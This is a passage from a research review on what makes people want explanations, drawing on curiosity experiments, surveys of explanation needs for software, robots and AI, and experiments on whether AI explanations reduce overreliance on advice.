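Bad outcomes and unexpected ones are also hard to tell apart, because people mostly expect things to go well. In a review of the early research, *"Spontaneous" Causal Thinking* (1985), Weiner named both unexpected events and failure to reach a goal as cues that prompt people to look for causes. His later example of a driver whose car fails to start has both features.

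Gerd Bohner and colleagues (1988) tried to separate the effect of surprise from the effect of a bad result. They led people to think that success on a supposed test of professional skills was either likely or unlikely, then gave them good or bad results. People thought more about causes after a bad result than after a good one, and their expectations made no clear difference. This suggests that studies that found surprise makes people look for causes may have partly measured disappointment.

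Kanazawa (1992), in *Outcome or expectancy?*, came to the opposite conclusion. He argued that the studies that found an effect of bad outcomes had either prompted people for causes or failed to vary badness and unexpectedness properly. In his first experiment, with 44 participants and stricter controls, only unexpectedness had an independent effect on spontaneous thinking about causes.

Bohner's result suggests that an applicant who has learned to expect refusals should still want to know why the bank turned her down, while Kanazawa's suggests that she may not think about it much. The experiments on each side are too small to settle which is right. A later review, *When do past events require explanation?* (Bruckmüller, Hegarty and colleagues, 2017), still states that negative events require explanation more than positive ones.

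### Children and contradictory outcomes

Cristine Legare, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman (2010) avoided the problem of disappointment by using outcomes the children had no stake in. In two studies, 80 preschool children learned that certain objects made a box light up and others did not. They then saw two outcomes at once, one that fitted what they had learned and one that contradicted it, such as an object of the right kind that did not light its box. When an experimenter asked why that had happened, without saying which outcome she meant, the children tended to explain the contradictory one. They often explained it by something hidden inside the object, even though it looked just like the ones that worked.

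The experimenter asked the "why" question, so the study does not show that children would have asked it themselves. But both outcomes were in front of the children, so their choice is good evidence of which one they thought needed explaining.

More surprise does not always produce more curiosity. Lewry, Gorucu and colleagues (2023) showed 77 adults and 36 children aged four and five things that were ordinary, unlikely, slightly counterintuitive or very counterintuitive, and asked which they would like to learn more about. Adults and five-year-olds preferred unlikely things to ordinary ones, and slightly counterintuitive things to unlikely ones. They did not reliably prefer very counterintuitive things to slightly counterintuitive ones.

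### Looking back and looking ahead

A magic trick surprises the audience, leaves them unsure how it worked, and gives them reason to think they would learn something if the magician explained it. Any of these could make them want an explanation, and most experiments on surprise cannot separate these possible causes.

Liquin and Lombrozo set out to separate these possibilities in three studies with 867 adults. They call a trigger of curiosity backward-looking if it compares an observation with what the person already believes, and forward-looking if it concerns what she expects to gain from an explanation. Participants read "why" questions, said on a seven-point scale how curious they were about each answer, and rated each question on up to 13 possible triggers. These were the main ones:

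| Trigger | Direction | What participants rated |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Backward | How surprising the fact was |
| Novelty | Backward | How new the claim was to them |
| Knowledge gap | Backward | How unsure they were of the answer |
| Expected learning | Forward | How far the answer would teach them something new |
| Learning potential | Forward | Whether there was anything to learn from the answer, even for someone who knew it |
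| Future usefulness | Forward | How useful the answer would be to them later |

In the first study, 195 people each rated their curiosity about eight questions from an internet forum, such as why ice cubes crackle when someone pours liquid on them. They could then choose three to have answered. This tested whether people would act on the curiosity they reported, and to some extent they did. A curiosity rating one standard deviation higher went with 69 per cent higher odds of choosing the question, roughly the difference between choosing it three times in eight and half the time.

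The backward-looking ratings, such as surprise, together accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in curiosity. When Liquin and Lombrozo added the forward-looking ratings, which measured expectations about the answer, the figure rose to 51 per cent. Because they entered the backward-looking ratings first, the 21 per cent includes any variation that both sets could explain. The extra 30 points are therefore due to the forward-looking ratings alone. The best individual predictors across the studies were expected learning, learning potential and future usefulness.

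The ratings were much worse at predicting which answers people chose to read. The backward-looking ones accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in those choices, and both sets together for 9 per cent. Choosing three questions out of eight is a cruder measure than a seven-point scale, which may explain part of the difference. The wording may also have raised the higher figures, because saying that you are curious about an answer is almost the same as saying that you expect to learn from it.

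Somebody had already thought each forum question worth asking, so in the second study, with 187 people, Liquin and Lombrozo added questions that hardly anyone would ask, such as why lizards are found in gardens. They built these from a database of links between words. The main triggers worked in much the same way for both sets of questions.

A statistical analysis then grouped the triggers into three clusters, based on which ratings rose and fell together. One concerned learning about the thing in question, another whether the answer would be useful in other cases, which the researchers call "export", and the third surprise and novelty. The knowledge gap fell into the learning cluster, although it is a judgement about what a person knows now. People apparently treat not knowing an answer as a sign that they would learn from it, but don't treat surprise the same way.

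One part of the third study used more forum questions, and the other used questions that people had posted under photographs. The table shows how much of the variation in curiosity each cluster predicted by itself.

| Questions | Learning | Use in other cases | Surprise and novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum and unasked questions (Study 2) | 20% | 18% | 6% |
| New forum questions (Study 3a) | 31% | 8% | 11% |
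| Questions about photographs (Study 3b) | 19% | 6% | 23% |

With the photographs, surprise and novelty mattered slightly more than expectations about learning. Liquin and Lombrozo had predicted that surprise and novelty would play a larger role here, because participants had never seen the photographs before, whereas familiar facts about ice or food can cause only limited surprise. The finding that expectations about learning matter most is therefore well supported for familiar facts but less so for new situations.

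A decision is usually new to the person it affects, so the photographs are probably a better guide than the forum questions to what makes people ask why about decisions. Some of the questions about the photographs even concerned people's choices. For example, someone asked why only one of two dogs on a snowy hill was on a leash. But the photographs differed from the forum questions in subject as well as novelty, so either difference could have made surprise more important for the photographs.

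Whether a fact was good or bad hardly affected curiosity in these studies, contrary to what Wong and Weiner's work would suggest, probably because people have little at stake in facts such as ice cubes crackling. Ratings based on Grimm's account and on Wong and Yudell's also predicted curiosity poorly, though a single question for each account was a rough test. The question for Grimm's account asked participants how easily they could imagine a world in which the fact was false, but his account excludes alternatives that are merely imaginable.

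All of this evidence is correlational. An unpublished 1992 experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues, described by Liquin and Lombrozo, comes closer to showing a cause. The researchers showed people a list of American states and asked how curious they were about the rule connecting the states. People were more curious when the list was longer, perhaps because the rule would then explain more. This supports the idea that people anticipate what they would gain from an explanation, since a longer list is not obviously more surprising.

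People can also misjudge how much they have to learn. In a study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, participants greatly overestimated how well they understood things like zippers and helicopters until they had to explain them. Similarly, a loan applicant who wrongly thinks she knows how banks decide may not ask why she was refused, even though an explanation would teach her a good deal.

### Curiosity and "demanding an explanation"

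Wanting an explanation differs slightly from thinking that something calls for one. In *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) asked people to rate how far various questions "demand an explanation". In the first study, with 72 adults, each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with about 20 per cent higher odds that people would choose to read the answer, after adjusting for how well they thought they already knew it.

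In a second study, 74 adults gave both this rating and a curiosity rating. Surprise and novelty predicted the two about equally well. But expected learning and future usefulness predicted curiosity better, whereas a question seemed to demand an explanation mainly when the answer looked complicated and likely to need an expert.

This is some evidence that people distinguish what they would like to know from what needs explaining. But it isn't clear what participants meant by "demand". Someone might say that the tides demand an explanation because the subject is difficult, without thinking anybody owes her one. The study also used forum questions about matters of fact, for which nobody in particular is responsible, and people might use the word differently about a refused loan.

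### Gold mines and a thief

Another limitation of ratings is that nobody can check whether a participant's "surprise" is distinct from her expectation of learning. In *Quantifying Curiosity*, Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo (2020) replaced the ratings of triggers with calculated quantities. They used a version of the bandit task, in which a person learns by trial and error how often each of several options pays off.

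Participants watched miners dig in one of two mines 50 times, and each dig produced gold or rocks. They knew that a bandit replaced the gold with rocks on 30 per cent of digs, but they did not know how good either mine was. After each dig, they used a slider to rate how curious they were about why the outcome had occurred, that is, whether the bandit had intervened.

The researchers used a Bayesian model to work out what an ideal learner would believe after each dig. The calculation is simplest if we suppose that the learner already knows the chance θ that a mine yields gold when the bandit stays away. She then expects gold with probability 0.7θ, and her surprise is the difference between this number and what happened, counting gold as 1 and rocks as 0. If she sees rocks, the probability that the bandit was responsible is

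z = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − θ))

If she sees gold, z is zero, because the bandit never leaves any. Her uncertainty about the bandit, in bits, is

H = −z log₂ z − (1 − z) log₂ (1 − z)

H is zero when she is sure of the answer and reaches its maximum of 1 when both answers are equally likely. For a good mine with θ = 0.7 and a poor one with θ = 0.3, the results are:

| Outcome | Surprise | Probability of the bandit | Uncertainty about the bandit |
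|---|---|---|---|
| Gold from the good mine | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Rocks from the good mine | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Gold from the poor mine | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Rocks from the poor mine | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

If surprise alone drove curiosity, people would be most curious about gold from the poor mine, which is the most surprising outcome but leaves nothing to find out about the bandit. Rocks from the poor mine are the least surprising outcome, yet the learner who sees them can hardly tell whether the bandit was there.

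The model also calculates how much the learner would find out about the mine from being told whether the bandit had come. This depends on how much she already knows. Suppose a new mine could be anything from useless to perfect, and the first dig produces rocks. If the bandit took the gold, her best estimate of the mine stays at 50 per cent, but if he did not, it falls to 33 per cent. If she already knew as much about the mine as a hundred undisturbed digs would teach her, the answer might move her estimate only from 70 to 69 per cent.

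Liquin and colleagues ran the task with 101 adults, then repeated it with more natural sequences of digs and 99 other adults. The next table shows how strongly each quantity predicted curiosity, controlling for the others. A value of 0.38 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in the quantity was associated with a 0.38-standard-deviation increase in curiosity.

| Quantity | First experiment | Second experiment |
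|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty about the bandit | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Expected learning about the mine | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Uncertainty about the mine made little or no difference. All the quantities together accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in curiosity in the first experiment and 31 per cent in the second. Without surprise and uncertainty about the mine, the figures were still 32.5 and 30 per cent. In the second experiment, people were less curious after more surprising outcomes, but this no longer held once the researchers allowed for how much there was to learn.

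This result does not clearly favor forward-looking triggers. Learning whether the bandit came would remove all uncertainty about him, so the amount a person expects to learn about him equals her present uncertainty. No experiment of this design can show whether people are curious because they are unsure now or because they expect to learn something. Only expected learning about the mine is purely forward-looking, and its effect was less than half as large in the second experiment as in the first.

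### Candy machines

Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo (2021), in *Developmental Change in What Elicits Curiosity*, replaced the mines with candy machines and the bandit with a squirrel called AJ. Fifty-five children aged five to nine and 55 adults each made 20 choices between two machines. AJ interfered a third of the time, taking candy away for some participants and adding it for others, so a good outcome could be as puzzling as a bad one. To show how much they wanted to know whether AJ had interfered, participants picked one of four pictures of a raised hand, from small to large.

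Children and adults were both most curious when they had the most to learn, but the link was about twice as strong in adults. Surprise and uncertainty about the machine explained little more of the adults' curiosity once the researchers accounted for expected learning. Children were also more curious when they were unsure how good a machine was, and less curious when an outcome was surprising.

That last result seems inconsistent with the finding that children preferred to explain contradictory outcomes. One possible reason is that an empty candy machine is only mildly surprising, whereas an object that stops working for no visible reason breaks a rule the child has just learned. The failed object also left the children with a fault to discover. Liquin and colleagues mention a study in which infants did not explore after a surprising event if they immediately saw what had caused it. They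 also caution that their model may describe children's thinking less well than adults'.

*A computational approach to disentangling the triggers of curiosity* reports a larger set of experiments with much the same pattern. In two studies with 848 adults, curiosity depended more on how much people would learn about the immediate question, such as whether someone had interfered, than on surprise, uncertainty, or how much the answer would help with the broader task. In a third study, with 310 participants, curiosity was again more strongly linked to learning about the immediate question in adults than in children aged five to nine.

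A refused applicant's immediate question is why the bank said no, and her broader question might be how banks judge people like her. If the results carry over, she will be curious mainly about her own refusal, even where the broader lesson would be more useful. But the game's question had only two possible answers, and an applicant may not know the possible answers to hers. No one has shown that people estimate expected learning in the same way when they can't list the answers.

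### From ice cubes to loan refusals

None of these experiments varied how much a decision mattered to the person it affected. The closest measure is future usefulness, but that is about what a person could do with the answer, not how the decision affects her. Weiner's early suggestion that importance leads people to ask why is still reasonable, but the studies of ice cubes and candy machines do not test it.

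The knowledge gap also differs from incompleteness because it concerns the observer's knowledge rather than the decision-maker's. An applicant can be very unsure why a bank refused her even if the bank considered everything it should have. She can also feel certain she knows why even though the bank's system left out something important.

If people ask why when they expect to learn something useful, as the forward-looking findings suggest, they will stop asking once they expect a useless answer. An institution that measures the need for explanations by counting requests could therefore underestimate it. Suppose a bank replies to every question with the same vague letter. Applicants who have received it before, or heard about it from friends, may not bother to ask, and the bank could conclude that nobody wants explanations. This is an inference from studies of other subjects, but a bank could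 test it by improving the letter for half its applicants and comparing how many in each group ask about a later refusal.

Other people can also make someone curious. In *Explanation-seeking curiosity in childhood*, Liquin and Lombrozo include another person's surprise or question among the cues that lead children to want an explanation. Something similar may have happened with the Apple Card, when one customer's complaint about his wife's credit limit led others to compare theirs. The bank's decisions had not changed, but more people had a reason to wonder about them.

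People also want explanations they aren't entitled to. If a bank refused a loan to a famous actor, thousands of strangers might want to know why, but the bank would owe them no explanation and would probably wrong the actor by giving one.

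## Surveys of when people want explanations from AI and other software

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about credit scores, phone apps, self-driving cars and household robots, which psychologists' experiments on curiosity have mostly left out. The answers depend heavily on how researchers phrase the questions.

### Free offers and guesses

*Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes two unreliable ways to ask people what explanations they want. If researchers describe an explanation and ask whether people would like it, people tend to say yes because they see no downside. Software researchers call this the "why-not mentality". If researchers instead ask which explanations people would want from a program, people have to imagine needs they may never have had, so many of their answers are guesses.

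*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) describes an experiment in which 372 people saw a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The experiment had six versions, which differed in how the robot moved and whether it shook its head. Participants thought the robot should explain itself in all six. Any failure may create a strong need for an explanation, or people may accept whatever explanation is on offer. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities because the robot failed in every version.

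In an earlier study, Deters's group avoided the problem by making explanations available at every point in a program and counting which ones people took the time to open. But writing all those explanations is impractical for a large system. Most researchers have settled for easier methods, such as making people give something up for an explanation or asking them about past times when they needed one.

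### Accuracy, appeal and a red-light fine

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes five three-hour workshops that researchers from Google and the polling company Ipsos held in late 2019, two in Germany and one each in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each workshop had 12 participants, chosen to vary in age, income, education and experience with technology. After an hour's introduction to AI, they discussed imagined systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit or helping the police.

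Each system came in three versions, which differed mainly in accuracy and in whether they offered explanations, appeals or oversight. The most accurate version was right 95 per cent of the time but could not give reasons. The researchers exaggerated some of these differences to prompt discussion, so what people said is better evidence of how they reason than of what they would accept from a real system.

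Participants mostly wanted explanations so that they could spot wrong data, find grounds for an appeal, or learn what to change before applying again. A few worried that doctors would stop learning about strokes if a system made the diagnosis without giving reasons.

Participants did not want explanations for everything. An American participant said that a driver caught on camera running a red light should simply get the fine, because the facts are beyond dispute. A German participant said much the same about a photograph of an illegally parked car, as long as the photograph was completely accurate. This condition fits the earlier formula, in which an explanation is worth nothing if there is no chance of error. But a driver may have crossed the red light to let an ambulance pass. She already knows why she was fined, so an appeal might help her but an explanation would not.

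For decisions about strokes, participants often put accuracy and speed first. One Finn said that a good explanation is not much consolation "if you're already in a casket". For police use of face recognition, some put transparency first, because a wrong match could send them to prison and they would have to prove their innocence. Both decisions are very serious, yet they led people to opposite priorities. Woodruff and colleagues conclude that severity was often not the main consideration and could not by itself predict whether people thought an explanation should be required.

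One reason is that an explanation helps only if someone can use it in time. A stroke patient can't contest a diagnosis in the few minutes available, while a suspect may have months to prepare a defence. Participants asked whether a person would get a second chance and could act on what she learned. They also noticed that the importance of an explanation depends on the person's role, since an employer might care most about accuracy and a job applicant about the explanation.

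They disagreed about whether an appeal could replace an explanation. Two Americans called the explanation the foundation of any appeal. Another doubted that they would understand an explanation of a credit score and preferred the most accurate system, as long as they could appeal and discuss the score with someone. One participant chose a police system that was right only 75 per cent of the time, reasoning that nobody would trust it enough to use its results as evidence. A reputation for accuracy can indeed make a wrong decision harder to overturn.

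### Questions about everyday software

In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) asked 84 adults to name the three programs they had used most recently and say what had confused or frustrated them about each. The researchers didn't offer any explanations, but found 315 needs for explanation in the answers, some explicit and others only implied. People asked about recent use have to imagine less, though they have probably forgotten many small points of confusion.

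They sorted the needs into five categories, which colleagues at Leibniz University Hannover have used in several later studies. *Do Users' Explainability Needs in Software Change with Mood?* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the answers of 66 people from the same survey. Deters and colleagues surveyed another 66 people in late 2024. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues, 2027), a preprint from November 2026, reports a study of 13 employees of a German company. The employees read use cases, step-by-step descriptions of how a person and a program carry out a task, and could note beside each step anything they needed explained.

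| Category | Typical question | Obaidi and colleagues (240 needs) | Deters and colleagues (163 needs) | Burgath and colleagues (153 needs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | How do I do this? | 49% | 61% | 34% |
| System behaviour | Why did it do that? | 32% | 21% | 44% |
| Domain knowledge | What does this term mean? | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| Privacy and security | Why does it want my data? | 6% | 7% | 7% |
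| User interface | Why has this button moved? | 4% | 2% | 1% |

In the first two studies, about half or more of the needs were requests for instructions, such as how to quote a message in a group chat, rather than questions about a decision. Only the questions about system behaviour, and perhaps some of those about privacy, resemble a loan applicant asking why they were refused. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how often people want decisions explained.

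The method also affects how many needs people report. Burgath and colleagues collected about 12 needs per person in roughly 45 minutes, while the survey by Deters and colleagues produced about two per person. A text box beside every step encourages comments, although writing them takes effort and participants commented on only about 9 per cent of the steps they read. The use cases probably also directed attention to system behaviour, because they describe what the system does at each step. Burgath and colleagues add that people may have forgotten steps of a familiar task and so asked about things that don't puzzle them in practice.

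Their study gives some evidence that people need more explanations in new situations. The company had only recently introduced one of the two programs, Envilio, which helps engineers design electrical grids. Its use cases prompted 105 needs for explanation, compared with 48 for Microsoft Teams, which the staff used every day. The descriptions of the use cases were about equally long for both programs. But Envilio is also a specialist tool, so it might have raised more questions even after years of use.

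Deters and colleagues also asked what people did and felt when they needed an explanation, hoping that software could detect these signs. The most common sign, mentioned 44 times, was going back and forth between screens. People also described 43 events in the software. Most often, it had done something unusual, such as taking a long time to load. People mentioned using a function for the first time or after an update 11 times, errors nine times and security risks three times.

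A program that relied on such signs would miss some needs. Only one of the 11 needs about privacy and security came with behaviour that a program could detect. A person who wonders why an app wants personal data may enter it and carry on. Similarly, a refused loan applicant may read the letter once and do nothing that shows the bank she is puzzled.

People mostly reported unpleasant feelings. They mentioned annoyance 47 times, anger 34 times and concern 30 times, but curiosity only 15 times. In everyday software, wanting an explanation seems to have more to do with being held up than with the curiosity psychologists have studied. This fits Wong and Weiner's finding that people ask about causes most when an outcome is both bad and unexpected.

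A person's general mood seems to matter much less. Obaidi and colleagues compared people's needs for explanation with how cheerful they usually were and how much their moods swung. People with more changeable moods asked somewhat more about the user interface (a correlation of 0.33), and older people somewhat less (−0.25). But only 10 of the 240 needs concerned the interface, and none of the main hypotheses held up after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They measured temperament, not how people felt at the time, so their result is compatible with the annoyance that Deters and colleagues recorded.

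### Complaints that nobody asked for

App reviews avoid both problems with asking, because reviewers write unprompted. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2023) found that 77 of 1,730 reviews of eight apps expressed a need for explanation. In a larger set of 5,564 reviews, which included the first, 285 (5.1 per cent) did.

About a third of the 285 were mainly complaints that an explanation alone would not have fixed, such as a missing feature. Others asked how to use the app, why it was designed a certain way or what had caused an error. A few came close to questioning a decision. For example, one reviewer couldn't understand why their credit score had dropped by 7 points after rising by 10 over three months.

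The 5 per cent figure probably underestimates how often users are puzzled. Droste and colleagues point out that writing a review takes effort, so people do it mainly when they are very frustrated. The count also depends on who labels the reviews. Two people who independently labelled the same 485 reviews agreed on about 95 per cent of them, but largely because most clearly expressed no need for an explanation. Of the 37 reviews that at least one person marked as expressing a need, both marked only 13.

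The reviews also don't show more demand for explanations where more is at stake. The share that expressed a need was 4.8 per cent for both a credit-reporting app and an app that patients use to follow their medical care, and 15 per cent for the McDonald's app. A company that ranked its products' need for explanation by how often people ask for one would therefore put the McDonald's app above the credit-reporting app. However, the samples are small, and reviewers comment on the whole app rather than on a decision about them.

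### Watching cars and robots

Researchers who study self-driving cars and robots can show every participant the same event. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 18 people, mostly students, 38 short driving clips and asked them to imagine being a passenger in a self-driving car. After each clip, participants rated how necessary an explanation was from 1 to 10. People can still be generous with their ratings, but a scale allows comparisons between situations. Average ratings ranged from 2.27 to 8.22, so participants considered explanations more necessary in some situations than in others.

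Of the situations the researchers compared, near-crashes were most strongly associated with high ratings, followed by lane changes and slowing down. Stop signs and pedestrians made almost no difference. The correlation for near-crashes was only 0.18, so near-crashes accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. Much of the rest came from differences between people. They disagreed least about a clip of sudden braking and most about one in which the car gradually sped up. Drivers the researchers classed as aggressive gave ratings 18 per cent lower than cautious drivers did.

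Shen and colleagues suggest that whether people want an explanation depends on whether something unexpected happens. But a near-crash is dangerous as well as unexpected, and participants didn't rate how surprised they were, so the ratings could equally reflect how significant the event was. To separate surprise from significance, researchers would need clips in which a car does something odd but harmless, such as stopping on an empty road, and others in which it drives as expected through danger.

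People may say yes to an explanation simply because it requires nothing of them. Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem differently in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* They showed 186 people 16 videos of robots and asked how the robot should respond afterwards, with options such as explaining, apologising or asking for help. None of these would require anything of the viewer, so a general readiness to say yes could not by itself make people favour explanations over the other options.

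According to *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (2024), the study's public data set, the videos covered seven kinds of situation: errors, inabilities, uncertainty, inefficient actions, breaches of social norms, unforeseen circumstances and ordinary success. An explanation of why the robot acted as it did was one of the two highest-rated responses in every kind of situation except ordinary success. The experiment with the cup lacked such a comparison, and this exception suggests that people don't accept just any explanation they are offered.

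Lennart Wachowiak said people want explanations when, for example, a robot breaks a social norm or is unsure how to carry out a request (*Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024*, a 2024 news item from his doctoral training centre, STAI CDT). His project page, *When, What, and How to Explain?*, adds errors and inabilities to these examples.

Surprise itself is the subject of Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. They asked 33 people from several universities to imagine a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. In one scene, the user asks it to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. For each scene, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. If the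 researchers entered the ratings as the numbers 1 to 5, their results imply that

odds of wanting an explanation = 0.22 × 3.3^surprise

This gives a probability of 42 per cent for someone who is not at all surprised, 89 per cent for a surprise rating of 3 and 99 per cent for a rating of 5.

This is the most direct survey evidence that surprise matters, but the estimate is rough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.9 to 5.6, and is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats 120 answers from 33 people as if each came from a different person. The 42 per cent figure for people who felt no surprise may partly reflect the why-not mentality. Little was at stake in any of the scenes, so the study can't show whether surprise matters more than significance.

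Wang and colleagues turned the result into a rule for robots. The robot keeps a list of which actions the user expects to follow one another. If its next action is not on the list, it explains the action and then adds it, so that it won't explain the same thing twice. The rule seems sensible for a robot handling cups, but a bank that followed it would explain a strange kind of refusal once and then treat it as normal, even if it was unfair. The same problem arises in the earlier example of the applicant who has learned to expect bias.

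Surprises and failures may also lead people to ask for different things. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) reports that people wanted to understand a robot's reasoning when it did something unexpected that was not a failure, but were more interested in how to fix it when it failed. Many questions about robots may not be about reasons. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people and sorted them into 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

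### What people rarely mention

In *Cases for Explainable Software Systems*, Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang (2021) had predicted without a survey that the more complex, costly and rare a system's behaviour is, the more explanation it needs. For example, someone growing hundreds of seedlings would want to know why a system advised cooling the greenhouse, but would care less why it recommended a film. The surveys support the prediction about rarity better than the one about cost.

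| What people name | Closest criterion | How well the surveys support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour | Surprise | Fairly well, especially for robots |
| Errors and failures | Surprise, and evidence of a mistake | Well, though people often want a repair instead |
| New software or functions | Surprise, or the user's own lack of knowledge | Somewhat, but many of the questions are about how to use it |
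| High stakes | Significance | Unclear: near-crashes rated highly, but in the workshops accuracy sometimes came first |
| Circumstances the system ignores | Incompleteness | Only in the workshops, where people mostly wanted a human to decide |

Incompleteness is the criterion people name least. Unterbusch and colleagues define a need for explanation in terms of "incomplete knowledge", but they mean the user's knowledge, not the system's. A robot that is unsure where to go is closer to this criterion, but it at least detects that something is missing, whereas a system whose developers left out part of the goal does not.

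The workshop participants came closest to describing incompleteness when they talked about "soft factors". They doubted that a hiring program could tell whether someone would fit into a team, or that a medical program could tell how much a patient was suffering from a bad hip. One American imagined a parent whose child falls out of a tree, leaving medical bills that disrupt all the family's other finances, in which case a credit score would reflect the missed payments but not the accident that caused them.

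In such cases they usually wanted a person who could make an exception. Woodruff and colleagues call this negotiability, meaning the chance to ask a decision-maker to look beyond its usual criteria. Telling the parent she was refused because of missed payments would be accurate, but it would not get the medical bills considered. If there was someone she could appeal to, the explanation might still help by showing her which fact to raise.

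People can notice this kind of gap because they know their own lives. The parent knows about the accident and can see that the form has no space for it. People are much less likely to notice that developers trained a system on the wrong target. The pneumonia model described earlier rated patients with asthma as low-risk because past patients like them had received intensive care. A patient sent home because of that rating would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, and might well have been pleased.

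People's failure to mention incompleteness is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Most of these surveys asked members of the public about software they use or robots they might one day own. A survey of doctors, auditors and developers who had found such faults in their own systems might produce a very different list.

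## Experiments on when explanations of AI decisions are used and help

People who want an explanation do not always read it, and reading it does not always help them decide better. Surveys mostly measure whether people want explanations, but experiments can also record whether people look at them and whether their decisions improve. In most of these experiments, a person gets advice from an AI system and then makes the decision, so the results are more informative about loan officers, for example, than about loan applicants.

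### Liking an explanation and deciding better

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 American adults answer difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering, participants saw a response from a language-model assistant. The researchers had prepared these responses, half of them wrong, and varied whether each included an explanation and whether it included links to sources. The explanations gave details that supported the answer, but did not necessarily describe how the model had reached it.

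| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Would ask a follow-up question when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 47% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 26% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Without sources, an explanation made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. They rated the justification 5.5 out of 7 on average, whether the answer was right or wrong. Far fewer people wanted to ask anything further after an explanation, so explaining a wrong answer removed much of the demand for a better explanation.

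Sources helped more, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they reached the right one 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent when they didn't. That difference may overstate the benefit of reading, because people chose when to click.

Contradictions in an explanation sometimes helped people notice that an answer was wrong. The answer to a question about Brazil's share of its continent's population was yes, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so the particular questions may account for part of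 the gap.

### Disagreement and attention

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had planned to study trust and assumed that participants would read the explanations. Participants predicted whether each of 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, based on grades, family background and finances. For each student, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. The analysis covers 283 people. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had influenced it most, shown by highlighting, a bar chart or text.

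The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to pick the wrong option, and 87 per cent of those who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. People took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI's suggestion matched their first choice as when it differed. This suggests that people look more closely at an explanation when the suggestion surprises them.

Both measures have limits, however. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so the result doesn't show how many would have noticed it after a disagreement. Even people who saw no explanation made their final choice faster when the AI agreed with them, so people spent some of the extra time after a disagreement reconsidering the case rather than reading.

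Closer attention did not make people much better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Text explanations held people's attention longest. Participants with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73 per cent) as when it was right (77 per cent). Overall accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent for first choices to 72.3 per cent for final ones, slightly below the 73 per cent that people would have reached by always accepting the AI's suggestion.

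It still makes sense to pay more attention after a disagreement. Suppose that a person is right 65.5 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. The probability that the AI is wrong is then

- when they agree: (0.345 × 0.27) / (0.345 × 0.27 + 0.655 × 0.73) ≈ 0.16
- when they disagree: (0.655 × 0.27) / (0.655 × 0.27 + 0.345 × 0.73) ≈ 0.41

But about a third of the AI's mistakes would occur when the person had made the same mistake and saw no reason to look further. If people and AI systems tend to find the same cases difficult, the share would be higher.

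### The cost of checking

Overreliance means following an AI system's wrong advice, and experimenters usually measure it as the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. In early experiments, explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Some researchers concluded that people inevitably trust anything that comes with an explanation.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simplified form, which is not the researchers' own, a person checks when

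P(the AI is wrong) × value of getting it right > effort of checking

This resembles the earlier formula for when an explanation is worth giving, but from the reader's side.

They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. For some participants it also highlighted a path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

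In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance, presumably because following a line through such a maze is much quicker than solving it. Writing the path out in words ("left, up, right") helped no more than giving no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

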